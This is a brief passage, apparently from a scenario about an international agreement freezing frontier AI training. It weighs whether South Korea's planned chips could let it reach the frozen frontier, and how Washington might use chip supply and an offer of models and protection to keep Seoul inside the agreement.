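The two leaders couldn't ignore middle powers indefinitely. With its planned 10,000 chips, South Korea would need about two years to repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's, at the speed assumed earlier for newer chips. A country outside the agreement could therefore approach the frozen frontier, and might pass it with more chips or better methods. South Korea buys its most advanced AI chips from Nvidia, which gives Washington a way to pressure it. An offer of good models and protection would give Seoul less reason to look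 for another supplier.
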